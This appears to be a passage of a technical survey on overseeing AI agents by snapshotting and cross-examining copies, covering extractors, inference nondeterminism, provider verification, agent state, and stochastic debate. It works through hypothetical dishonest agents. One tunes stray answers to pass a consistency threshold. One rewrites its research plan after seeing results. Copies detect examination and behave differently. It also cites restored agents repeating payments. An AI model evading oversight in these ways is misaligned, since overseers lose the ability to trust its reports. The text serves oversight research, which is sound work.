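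Kilian gave only an informal argument for this, and a later analysis needed PCPs with special properties. *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) proved the tightest bounds known for PCPs in general. Its extractor saves the prover's state just after the prover sends the root, and starts with a blank string of ℓ entries. It then sends fresh random bits, checks the openings that come back, copies any valid ones into the string, rewinds the prover to the saved state and repeats.

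### Why the fragments fit together

Without the commitment, this procedure could produce fragments of many different strings. Suppose Alice claims to have set three switches, each on or off, so that no two are in the same position. This is impossible, but Bob can ask about only two switches at a time, so Alice passes every time by answering "on" for the first one he names and "off" for the second.

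An extractor that rewinds her gets conflicting fragments. She says switch 2 is off when Bob asks about switches 1 and 2, but on when he asks about switches 2 and 3. Each fragment passes the test on its own, but no single setting of the three switches matches both.

If Alice has to commit to the positions of all three switches first, at least two of them match, and Bob picks a matching pair at least one time in three. To keep giving the answers she gave before, she would need to open her commitment to switch 2 both as on and as off, which with a Merkle tree means finding a hash collision. Chiesa and colleagues use the same reasoning for a string of any length. If the extractor receives two valid openings that disagree, it has broken the commitment scheme, so this must be about as rare as a successful attack on the scheme.

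The rebuilt string can also have gaps. Suppose that in each run, with probability δ, the prover is asked for a particular entry and opens it validly. The entry is still blank after *N* runs with probability (1 − δ)<sup>*N*</sup>. The gap matters only if the prover is asked for that entry and opens it validly in the next run, so the probability of a gap that matters is δ(1 − δ)<sup>*N*</sup>. This is at most 1/*N*, because the extractor soon finds entries that come up often, and entries that come up rarely are unlikely to be in the next challenge. Across all ℓ entries, the probability is at most ℓ/*N*.

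The extractor can therefore choose the risk ε that it is willing to accept and make *N* = ℓ/ε runs. This gives the bound of Chiesa and colleagues:

ε<sub>ARG</sub> ≤ ε<sub>PCP</sub> + ε<sub>VC</sub> + ε

The left side is the chance that a cheating prover convinces the verifier of a false claim. On the right, ε<sub>PCP</sub> is the chance that a false PCP passes its test, and ε<sub>VC</sub> is the chance that an attacker who can run about ℓ/ε times as long as the prover can open one commitment in two ways. The last term, ε, is the risk of a gap.

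For a PCP with ℓ = 1,000,000 entries and a risk of ε = 0.01, the extractor makes on the order of 100 million runs. Opening twenty entries in each run does not necessarily reduce that number twentyfold. Chiesa and colleagues point out that a PCP's test may always read the same nineteen entries, so each run reveals at most one new entry.

A slow extractor weakens the guarantee, so designers have to compensate with longer hashes. In an earlier version of this analysis, Chiesa and colleagues considered a PCP with 2<sup>30</sup> entries and attackers who can take 2<sup>60</sup> steps. The proof by rewinding needs a 309-bit hash to keep the chance of a successful attack below 2<sup>−40</sup>. About 160 bits are enough if the proof models the hash function as a random oracle, because the extractor can then read the string from the prover's look-ups without rewinding.

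Finding a contradiction takes far fewer runs than rebuilding the string. In a second analysis, Chiesa and colleagues run the prover once, pick one of the entries it opened, and rerun it with other challenges that include the same entry. If the first answer was not the one the prover gives most often for that entry, each valid rerun has at most a 50% chance of matching it. With twenty entries to check and ε = 0.01, eleven matching answers for an entry are enough. Reducing ε to one in a million would require only about fourteen more, whereas rebuilding the string would take 10,000 times as many runs as before. However, this method doesn't produce the string, and nobody knows whether an extractor can rebuild it with substantially fewer than ℓ/ε runs.

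Kilian's protocol is not special sound in Schnorr's sense. No reasonable number of accepted answers is certain to be enough for extraction, because they might all cover the same small part of the PCP. Chiesa, Ma and colleagues (2021) showed in *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* that if the challenges are random, slightly more answers than the PCP has entries will almost always be enough. They call this weaker property probabilistic special soundness.

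### An extractor that an overseer can run

Cryptographers use extractors mostly in hypothetical arguments. If someone could forge Schnorr signatures efficiently, an extractor would turn the forger into a fast program that finds secret exponents. Cryptographers believe that no such program exists, so they conclude that no efficient forger exists. They rarely expect anyone to run an extractor on a real prover, because the prover is usually somebody else's smart card or server, which nobody can rewind.

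An overseer with a snapshot can run the same loop on an actual agent. In debate, the overseer saves the agent just after it makes a claim. Similarly, Schnorr's extractor saves the card after its first message, and Kilian's saves the prover after it sends the Merkle root. All three save at that point because answers that follow different claims, first messages or roots can't be used together.

The calculations of how many runs are needed also apply to agents, but an overseer has to actually carry out the runs. In a proof, needing 100 million runs only weakens a bound. With an agent that takes one second per run, they would keep one computer busy for more than three years. If the agent is deterministic, an overseer with a list of questions needs only one run per question, because it doesn't have to wait for random challenges to cover the list.

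The longer calculation is useful when the overseer can't list the questions, for example because another model writes them. The argument about gaps doesn't depend on cryptography. Suppose the model draws its questions from at most 5,000 possibilities, some much more likely than others. After 100,000 questions, the chance that the next one is new is at most 5%. This bound doesn't apply to an opponent who deliberately looks for a question that nobody has asked.

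Checking an answer for consistency also takes less work here. The overseer can pick one important answer and put the same question to fresh copies of the agent, mixing it with different questions each time. If those other questions are chosen by the same random process as the original ones, a few matching answers are good evidence that the agent usually gives that answer.

A prover's average success rate can mislead an overseer about how long extraction will take. Bellare and Goldreich, in *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*, describe a prover that makes its random choices at the start. With half of the possible choices it succeeds every time, and with the other half it succeeds once in 2<sup>n</sup> attempts. It succeeds more than half the time overall, yet an extractor that keeps working on one bad set of choices may need 2<sup>n</sup>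 steps. They solve this by stopping each attempt after a limited time and starting again with new choices, while running several such searches with different limits in parallel. An overseer looking for a behaviour across many saved sessions could divide its computing time in the same way. If only one session matters, the overseer has to keep questioning that session's snapshot, however long this takes.

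Two answers from Schnorr's card are enough to calculate its secret number, because one equation connects every answer to that number. Alice's answers have no such equation. If one copy of her says "the iceberg" means the ice alone and another says it includes the air, the contradiction shows that something is wrong, but we can't calculate from the two replies what she originally meant or which step in her argument is false.

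Extractors also depend on being able to test each answer quickly. Schnorr's verifier compares two remainders and Kilian's checks a chain of hashes, so the extractor can discard any answer that fails. An overseer has no comparable test for an agent's explanation of what a sentence means.

A prover that regularly convinces Schnorr's verifier must have access to the secret, because otherwise it could answer correctly only by luck. But a debater can persuade a judge without knowing anything relevant, as the critics trained by Kenton and colleagues tried to do through emphasis alone. Rewinding such a debater may show that it has no coherent argument, but there may be no knowledge to extract.

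The overseer does have one advantage over the extractor, because it can read the saved state. Bellare and Goldreich do not let the extractor see the prover's private inputs or random choices, because their definition is meant to capture only the knowledge that the conversation demonstrates. For Schnorr's card, reading the saved state would reveal the 7 immediately. A language model's saved state may include private reasoning in readable text, but much of what the model has learned is spread across billions of numbers, so asking a copy is often the easier way to find out what it would say.

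Another difference is that copies of an agent can contradict each other by chance, because a language model may make a random choice at every word. Schnorr's card makes no random choices after its first message. In Kilian's protocol, two conflicting openings would amount to a hash collision, which is so unlikely that the proof can almost ignore it.

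## When the same snapshot gives different answers

When two copies of a language model contradict each other, the overseer needs to know whether the agent had no settled answer or whether the computers running it added noise.

### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

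This randomness is easy to control, because computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Most modern inference engines (the software that runs models) add a random number to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025). The same seed produces the same random numbers, so if the scores are also identical, the engine picks the same token.

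But the scores can change too, because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, it gets 100, rounding 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums among many processors, and how they split them depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is handling together. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

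In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab identified changing batch sizes as the main reason hosted models give varying answers. Many engineers had blamed processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but the company wrote that running a model rarely involves addition that depends on that order (quoted in Willison, 2025). Karvonen and colleagues report that 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs.

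A tiny difference can grow because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512, but after the first mismatch most pairs diverged almost immediately.

Answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a test that grouped 50 outputs per question, once by exact wording and once by meaning, with a language model judging which were equivalent. The answers had the same meaning more than 99% of the time. An overseer should therefore compare the meaning of the copies' answers rather than their wording. But questions about a disputed argument may produce more real disagreement than questions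 about a document.

Variation can also come from the provider, which may change the model or run it badly. Many providers use quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug that for weeks stopped Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, in which 11 gave answers that did not fit the published weights. Repeating the questions does not average out such differences. If the provider changes the model between the snapshot and the questions, the overseer is questioning a different agent.

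### Making a model repeat itself

Engineers can stop batch size from affecting answers by making the chips always add numbers in the same order. Two popular inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, offer this as an option, but it is slow. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. When only one of eleven requests on a server needed a repeatable answer, output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second because the whole batch had to use the slower method.

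Newer systems avoid much of this slowdown. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fills every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while the model is writing, so the chips always split the sums the same way. Producing one token for each of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the batch-invariant method and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun also attaches a random-number generator to each request, so the request keeps its random numbers if it moves within the batch.

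LLM-42 lets the model write at full speed, then recomputes the answer in blocks of fixed size. If the recomputed tokens differ, it goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. When one request in eleven had to be repeatable, it produced 911 tokens per second. This suits cross-examination because an overseer can limit the extra computation needed for repeatability to the requests that question a snapshot.

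Restoring a snapshot introduces another source of noise. Engines use one procedure to read many tokens at once and another to write one token at a time. If the overseer has saved only the conversation, the restored model reads words that the live model wrote. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested in *Vosti* whether the two procedures give exactly the same scores. With a Llama model on vLLM's standard settings, the scores matched at 53 of 384 positions. In vLLM's deterministic mode, all 384 matched. With a Gemma model in the same mode, only 5 or 192 matched, depending on which program performed one part of the calculation.

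Most of these mismatches are too small to change the chosen token. But they make comparing a copy with the live agent less reliable than comparing copies with one another, because the copies all processed the conversation in the same way.

Qin and colleagues define deterministic inference as a property of the whole system. Two requests with the same prompt and sampling state must produce scores that match to the last bit, up to the end of the shorter answer. Their engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They also give a computer-checked proof, which assumes that the chips and some of the software work as described. The engine is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang, and it does not guarantee the same answers across different hardware or software versions. An overseer who wants to repeat an answer next year therefore has to keep the software and a matching chip along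 with the snapshot.

### Checking that the saved model answered

An outside auditor may have to rely on the provider to run the copies. Publishing a hash of the snapshot commits the provider to one file, but doesn't show that this file produced a particular answer.

An auditor who has the model and can reproduce the provider's conditions exactly can check an answer by rerunning part of it. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) divides an answer into segments. If someone has altered the third of five segments, an auditor who gives the model the prompt and the first two will get a different third segment. But this can also happen with an unaltered answer if the auditor uses a different chip.

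Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates such noise. The auditor runs the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, which is much faster than generating it. Using the provider's seed, the auditor works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position. If the tokens match, the score is zero. If they differ, the score is the gap between their totals, so a near-tie scores low and an implausible token scores high. The auditor then averages the scores.

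In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. The method detected quantization to four bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, such as storing intermediate results with eight bits. An answer of 200 characters, the limit in the 2019 debate rules, is roughly 50 tokens. An auditor would need about six such answers to detect the four-bit quantization and up to a hundred to detect the subtler change.

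The shared seed makes cheating harder. Without it, the auditor can check only whether the text is plausible for that model. Karvonen and colleagues passed such a test with a quantized model by adjusting its temperature until its answers were, on average, as plausible as the original's. They also developed a check that compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect four-bit quantization from only two tokens. However, a provider could pass this check with an answer it wrote itself by running the model on that answer and submitting the genuine record. The token check therefore gives better protection in cross-examination, where the danger is that someone invents a copy's answer.

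Both checks require the model's weights, which many companies keep private. The test in *One Token Is Enough* requires only the model's answers. The tester asks trivial questions many times and compares how often each one-token answer appears. This can identify a model, but not the conversation in a particular snapshot. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model, and the server commits to the scores behind each choice. For an audited answer, the server then proves how far those scores are from the committed model's scores.

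Proving the entire calculation for every answer would be far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 30 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion weights, so a 50-token answer would take about a day.

### One seed or fresh randomness

An overseer who can control the randomness can save the seed with the snapshot, which makes the snapshot an oracle that always gives the same answer to exactly the same question. Alternatively, the overseer can draw new random numbers for each copy, so that the snapshot gives a probability distribution over answers.

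A saved seed can make an unsettled agent look consistent. Suppose that however Bob asks whether "the iceberg" means the ice alone, Alice's model gives "yes" a 70% chance and "no" a 30% chance. If every copy of Alice starts with the same random numbers and begins its reply with yes or no, they will all give the same answer, because the same random draw decides it for each of them.

Saving the seed may be good enough for a debate, because Bob can question a copy of Alice, find out which meaning she uses with that seed, and attack the step that fails. Kiwi and colleagues' result is another reason to save it, since the judge in their restricted game could check less when provers chose strategies at random. But the seed also gives Alice's copies the shared secret that Barnes and colleagues worried about, and it keeps the overseer from seeing that she had no settled meaning.

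Who picks the seed also matters. If Alice's developer picks it, the developer can try a thousand seeds and keep the one whose copies give the most convenient answers. The overseer should pick the seed after Alice has made her claim and before anyone questions her, or both sides can produce it with a coin toss.

Using fresh randomness in each run shows how often the agent gives each answer, and it doesn't require the engine to be exactly repeatable, but one contradiction no longer proves much. Copies of an honest agent can also disagree if the overseer took the snapshot before the agent had made its choice.

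### How many contradictions are too many

Suppose Bob puts one question to ten copies of Alice, each with fresh randomness. Each copy gives one meaning 70% of the time and a different meaning the other 30%. The probability that all ten copies agree is 0.7<sup>10</sup> + 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%, so Bob finds a contradiction about 97% of the time.

Suppose Alice is honest, but 2% of her answers contradict the rest. If Bob questions ten copies of her, the chance that he gets at least one such answer is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. With fifty copies, it is about 64%. If a single contradiction lost the debate, a dishonest Bob could beat honest opponents by questioning enough copies.

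The 2019 rules make this easier, because the questioner can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer the judge sees. A judge who sees two conflicting answers can't tell whether the copies split nine to one or five to five. The rules should require Bob to report every try and to say in advance how many copies he will ask, so that he can't keep asking until a stray answer appears.

The judge can then count how often the less common answer appears and rule against Alice only if it reaches a threshold.

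| Copies asked | Less common answer needed to lose | Honest Alice (2% stray answers) loses | Alice with a 70/30 split loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once | 18% | 97% |
| 10 | Twice | 1.6% | 85% |
| 20 | Three times | 0.7% | 96% |
| 20 | Four times | 0.06% | 89% |

With ten copies, a higher threshold protects honest debaters but catches fewer dishonest ones. Doubling the number of copies makes it possible to do both well.

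The threshold also has to account for how many different questions Bob asks. If he asks ten questions of twenty copies each and wins if any question produces three stray answers, an honest Alice loses about 7% of the time. Requiring four stray answers reduces this to 0.6%.

These figures assume that the judge knows how often an honest debater gives stray answers, but that rate depends on the question. If Bob asks something so vague that an honest Alice's copies split 80 to 20, she loses 79% of the time under the three-in-twenty rule. The overseer needs to compare her rate with the rate for honest agents on similarly difficult questions, which it could measure before the debate. It should also divide the tries among several neutral wordings of the question.

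A dishonest Alice who knows the threshold could give her second meaning only 5% of the time and would then pass the three-in-twenty test about 92% of the time. But 95% of her answers would commit her to the first meaning, which Bob could attack. If she switched meanings in the live debate to escape, she would be giving an answer that her copies rarely give.

The judge can also use the rarity of an answer as evidence. Suppose the live Alice gives an answer that only 2% of her copies give, just when it helps her. An honest Alice would give that answer by chance one time in fifty. If this happens in three unrelated disputes, and Bob has not picked those three from a much larger number, the probability that an honest Alice would give all three answers by chance is one in 125,000.

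### Debating about probabilities

Human judgement varies as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model it as asking a randomly chosen person, so a question such as whether a study has a clear flaw has a probability of yes instead of a fixed answer. In their protocol for such questions, Alice makes claims about these probabilities, and Bob can challenge any of them. The debate has one round for each step of the computation:

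1. Alice states the probability that the next answer is yes, given the earlier answers it depends on.
2. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1 using the coin toss between copies, and Alice records a yes if the number is no greater than her probability.
3. Bob makes his own estimate of the probability. If hers is too far from it, he stops the debate.
4. If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks the disputed question many times and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's probability. Alice wins if they are close enough, and Bob wins otherwise.
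5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded answer is the verdict.

In the caffeine review, Alice says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a flaw in a particular study. If Bob thinks the chance is 60%, he stops the debate. The judge then asks many people about that one study and doesn't have to examine the rest of the review.

Alice could still shift every probability by an amount too small to detect. Over a million steps, the shifts might change the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to satisfy a *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how much small errors can add up:

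change in the probability of a final yes < *K* × largest change in the probability of any single answer

If *K* is 1 and no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of a final yes changes by less than one point.

They contrast the average of many answers, which satisfies the condition well, with a calculation of whether the number of yes answers is odd. Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to say no, so the number of yes answers is zero, which is even. If each person instead has a 0.1% chance of saying yes, the average barely changes, but the number has a 43% chance of being odd. *K* is therefore more than 400 for this calculation. A majority vote among 1,000 people is in between, with a *K* of about 25 if opinion is almost evenly divided.

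The number of times the judge has to ask depends on *K*, because the protocol has the judge take 192*d*<sup>2</sup> ln 100 samples, where *d* = 150*K*. With *K* = 1, the judge needs about 19.9 million samples. The number grows with the square of *K*, so the evenly divided majority vote would need more than 12 billion. By comparison, a judge had to read only 23 bits in the circuit debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2026, where every step had a definite answer.

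The judge needs so many samples because the protocol requires a precise estimate, and making an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many samples. With *K* = 1, Alice loses if her probability differs from the judge's estimate by at least 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. The proof requires that estimate to be accurate to within 1/1,200 at least 98% of the time.

The proof also uses a loose bound on sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tighter bound, would give the same precision with 3.3 million samples. Getting within ten percentage points would take only 230 samples, but a dishonest Alice could then shift every answer by several points without being caught. Even the small shifts the protocol tolerates are enough to allow the information leak that Holland and colleagues described.

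The theorem guarantees that a true claim wins at least 60% of the time if Alice is honest, and that a false claim wins at most 40% of the time if Bob is honest. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates would raise reliability to 99%. The guarantee is useful mainly for very long computations. If a computation needed fewer than 20 million human judgements, the judge could carry it out once with less effort and be right more than two-thirds of the time.

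The honest debaters have to do even more sampling. In the proof, they take about 80 million samples to estimate one probability at each step of a million-step computation. They would not ask people, because the theory assumes that they can simulate human judgement accurately. A model that could output these probabilities directly would not need to sample, but its estimates would have to be just as precise.

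The authors wrote the computer-checked version of their proof in the programming language Lean. Irving (2023) called it "a fairly simple theorem" in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* explains that the Lean version counts only requests for judgements as time and defines the Lipschitz condition slightly differently. It also uses different constants, so the figure of 20 million applies to the published paper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure about the constants to trust those in the Lean version.

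## What a snapshot of an agent with memory and tools must contain

If a language model only talks, an overseer can restore its earlier state by deleting the later messages, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that early programs that solved text puzzles by trial and error went back a step in the same way, with almost no overhead.

Most agents now act through a program called a harness, which sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far, runs the commands the model writes, and adds the results to the conversation. Those commands can delete files, install software or send email, and deleting messages from the conversation does not undo these actions.

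Suppose Alice is an agent that does quantitative social science. She says she will test whether a training scheme raised wages, and the overseer takes a snapshot. Alice then calculates the effect for 200 subgroups, finds a surprisingly large one among men over fifty, and writes it up as if she had always planned to study them. The overseer wants to ask an earlier copy which group she meant to study. If the overseer restores only the conversation, the copy sees no messages about the results, but the results file is still in its folder, and the copy can open it before answering.

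The table lists what can go wrong with each part of an agent.

| Part of the agent | If the copy gets the later version | If the copy gets nothing, or an outdated version |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | It can read why the original changed its story | It has to guess what the original had decided |
| Memory and working files | It can look up what happened next | It has lost its notes and drafts |
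| Running programs | An open program may still hold later results | It has to start the program again, perhaps with different data |
| Other agents | They can tell it what happened | They may not remember what they had agreed |
| The clock | It can see how much time has passed | Its date may disagree with the outside world's |
| The outside world | It can find later events in an inbox or on the web | It may repeat a payment that it has no record of |

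### What existing systems save

Some developers already take snapshots of agents, mainly so that an agent can recover from mistakes or try several approaches. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll an agent back.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 systems by what they save. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save the conversation and the agent's progress through its task, but not its files. Hermes and Cline, two agents that edit code and run commands, save the project's files. E2B, which provides virtual computers for agents, saves the whole machine, including the memory of running programs.

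The researchers then ran 347 tasks on each of these five systems, restored a randomly chosen snapshot from each run and looked for differences that could affect the task. In 67% of the 1,735 runs, the snapshot left out something that mattered. In 28%, the restored agent combined parts from different moments. Neither problem occurred with E2B, although half of its runs still went differently when repeated, since models and tools are partly random.

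Restores that mixed state from different moments were most common with Hermes and Cline, occurring in about 70% of runs for each. Cline lets users restore the files and the conversation separately. Hermes restores the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Restoring Alice with Hermes could therefore delete her results file but leave several messages about its contents. Hermes also skips files larger than 10 megabytes, so a results file above that size might not be deleted.

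Even a snapshot of a whole virtual computer can miss part of the agent, because the harness may run on another machine and keep the conversation there. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software-engineering agents, therefore saves a copy of the disk with the matching conversation after every turn. It records only the parts of the disk that changed during the turn, so frequent snapshots take little storage. It does not save the state of running programs.

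Running programs matter because they can hold data that is no longer on the disk. If Alice has left a statistics program open, it may still hold the table of 200 effects after the overseer has restored her folder. Conversely, Dong and colleagues point out that a restored program may rely on files that have since changed.

DeltaBox saves files and program memory together. The DeltaBox paper reports that an agent's typical step changes about 12% of its program memory and 0.005% of its files, so the system saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the current layer of changes and adds an empty layer on top, so it can go back by switching layers. For programs, it keeps a frozen duplicate in memory and starts new copies from it.

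| System | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |

DeltaBox saves snapshots while the agent waits for the language model, so the agent loses no time. It can start 64 copies from one frozen program in at most about 5 milliseconds each. At these speeds, most of the time needed to question a copy is spent running the language model.

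It is hard to confirm that a restored copy is complete. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a system for web-browsing agents that saves the browser's memory as well as its files, then compares what the agent sees and its task score before and after restoring. The paper warns that these checks do not prove that the whole state matches. Restoring also closes the browser's network connections, which the copy could notice.

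### Notes from an abandoned future

Some recovery systems deliberately give a rewound agent information from after the snapshot. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent that gets stuck choose an earlier moment to return to. The system restores the conversation and the working folder from that moment, then adds the agent's own summary of what it learned, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong. On 82 engineering assignments, agents with this system succeeded more often than agents that carried on or started again with notes from earlier attempts.

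The system in *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly restores an agent's surroundings, then gives the agent a description of the restored state and the outcomes of earlier attempts. In a Mario platform game, an agent that used the system to retry from saved points scored fifteen times as much as one that could not. On system-administration and database tasks, the system added only 1% to 3% to the completion time.

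Such notes would ruin a cross-examination. Alice's copy would learn from a summary of the abandoned run that the large effect was among men over fifty, and could then say she had planned to study them all along. An overseer who uses a recovery system for questioning has to turn the notes off. Planarian stores them separately from the saved files and programs, so they should be easy to leave out.

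If the copies all use the same memory file, the first can also write down its answer and the others can repeat it. They would then agree even if Alice had never settled on a group. The overseer should therefore give each copy its own set of the files and discard any changes before starting the next copy.

### Other agents, the clock and the outside world

An agent may delegate work to other agents or share a project with them. If Alice asked a second agent to run the regressions, and the overseer restores only Alice, her copy can ask that agent what it found. But restoring everything at once can undo unrelated work. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, collected problems that users had reported with 12 agent products. In Cursor, a code editor, undoing one agent's changes also reverted the work of unrelated agents. To question Alice's copy, the overseer can restore the whole group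 in a separate environment or stop the copy from contacting the others.

A copy whose clock shows that three hours have passed since its last message can infer that someone has restored it. The date can also change what the saved text means. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in agents' saved states whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the snapshot, and the most common was "now", with 222 uses. If Alice's plan was to use "all the data available now", a copy restored next month will take this to include another month of data. Writing the actual date in the plan avoids the ambiguity. The overseer can also set the copy's clock back, but a web page with today's date would still reveal the real date.

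The web is an even more direct source of later information. If Alice has published her paper, a copy with a search engine can read it. Even a service that gives the copy no information may behave differently from before. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with an email service that has a test mailbox and a real one:

1. Cline selected the test mailbox and saved a snapshot just before adding a rule to forward its mail.
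2. It added the rule, then selected the real mailbox for a harmless check.
3. A malicious tool caused an error, and the user restored the earlier conversation.
4. Cline carried out the forwarding step again. The email service still had the real mailbox selected, so it began forwarding real messages.

The restored agent issued the same command as the original, but the command now had a different effect.

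Restoring an agent can also make it repeat actions that can't be undone. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, an agent transferred money through a simulated bank, then lost its record of the transfer when the researchers restored it. Banks usually catch accidental repeats by checking the payment's reference number, but the restored agent made up a new number each time. It paid twice in all ten trials, and never did so without a restoration. In another test, after an agent had used a single-use approval, the researchers restored it to a point when it still held the approval. The agent used the approval again in both attempts, but could not when the server kept its own list of used approvals.

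Changing when the system saves doesn't solve this. If it records a payment after making it, a crash in between leads to a second payment. If it records the payment first, a crash in between means the payment may never happen. Wu and colleagues caused such crashes in 96 tasks that involved payments, messages or changes to online resources. Saving afterwards failed in 90 of them and saving beforehand failed in 93.

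Planarian can reverse some outside changes. For example, it saves a database's old values before an agent edits them, so that it can restore them later. But no program can erase an email from the memory of someone who has read it, and an overseer who reversed Alice's changes to question her copy would also undo her real work. For questioning, the copy should run in a separate branch that leaves the original's environment unchanged.

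A copy that only has to answer questions doesn't need to pay anyone or send anything. The overseer can disconnect it from the network and let it read its own files. If it needs an outside tool, the overseer can replay the response the original received to the same request. Zheng and colleagues propose something similar for recovery, with a second language model deciding whether a new request means the same as an old one, but they haven't built it yet. If the original never made the request, the overseer has to simulate a response or refuse, and either could reveal to the copy that something is unusual.

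### Where a commitment could be stored

Even a perfect snapshot can't contain a decision the agent hadn't made. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A model says it has thought of an object, answers questions about it, and finally names it. If the user regenerates that last answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

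This happens because chance enters a language model mainly when it picks its next token. The model therefore has to write down a randomly chosen secret as tokens in a message, in private reasoning that the harness keeps, or in a memory file. Otherwise it can keep a secret only by working it out from the visible text the same way every time, for example by always choosing 7.

Baldelli and colleagues, who ran the Hangman test on language models, also offer a proof that a model limited to the public conversation cannot keep a secret word. Suppose *bat* and *rat* both fit the board and the player guesses B. The correct answer depends on the word, but the model's input is the same conversation in both cases, so its chance of answering yes must also be the same. The argument assumes that either word could have been the secret, because a model that used *rat* in every game would pass without any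 hidden memory.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden choices in 17 models. They asked each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model picks one number in each trial, its rates of saying yes to the ten numbers must add up to 1. For eleven models, the total was below 0.05 because they almost always said no.

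For the range 1 to 10, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09, which is close to 1. It said yes to 7 in about 60% of trials. But the total was 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20, so the result for 1 to 10 was probably a coincidence. A total of 1 doesn't show that a model is answering honestly from a single choice, though a total far from 1 rules that out.

Huang and colleagues also had models think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and finished only 13.5% of its games without a contradiction. The researchers attributed this to the model not having stored an object. But when they told the model the object at every step and gave it the correct size and weight rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, so most of the failures may have been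 mistakes in comparing objects. An overseer who asks a copy hundreds of questions should expect even honest agents to contradict themselves, at least with models of that generation.

Ordinary memory software doesn't provide the missing storage. Baldelli and colleagues tried four systems that save and retrieve information from conversations, and models using them passed the Hangman test in only 0% to 14% of runs. These systems store what someone has said, but the model chooses the secret word without saying it. The researchers then gave the models a private notepad, which the harness had them rewrite after every turn.

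| Model | Hangman, notepad after every turn | Hangman, model decides when to write | Patient with a hidden illness, notepad after every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 98% | 72% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 100% | 78% | 56% |

The last column, where the model plays a patient for a medical student to diagnose, shows that storage is necessary but not always enough. Keeping all its private reasoning did not improve Qwen3 32B's score as a patient, which was 16%, and without a notepad it often gave the illness away. The notepad usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full private reasoning used.

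This suggests that the overseer should have Alice write down which group she will study, then save that note in the snapshot with everything else. She can keep the note private. If she later rewrites it to say "men over fifty", copies restored from the snapshot will still have the old version. If she leaves it blank, the copies have nothing to look up, and their answers may show only which groups the model tends to suggest.

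### Keeping a copy from recognising its situation

Even if the overseer has saved everything and blocked every source of later information, Alice's copy may still be able to tell that it is a copy, because its network connections have closed, a tool no longer works, or the question sounds like an examiner's. Alice could then follow one rule for examinations and another for the main debate. Her copies would all agree, but their answers would not show how she behaves in the main debate.

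The overseer can compare the copies with the live agent if both face the same question, but sometimes that comparison comes too late. For example, an overseer may want to use copies to find out whether Alice, the live agent, would leak patients' records, since a single leak by her would do the damage. The copies can show this only if they can't tell their situation from hers.

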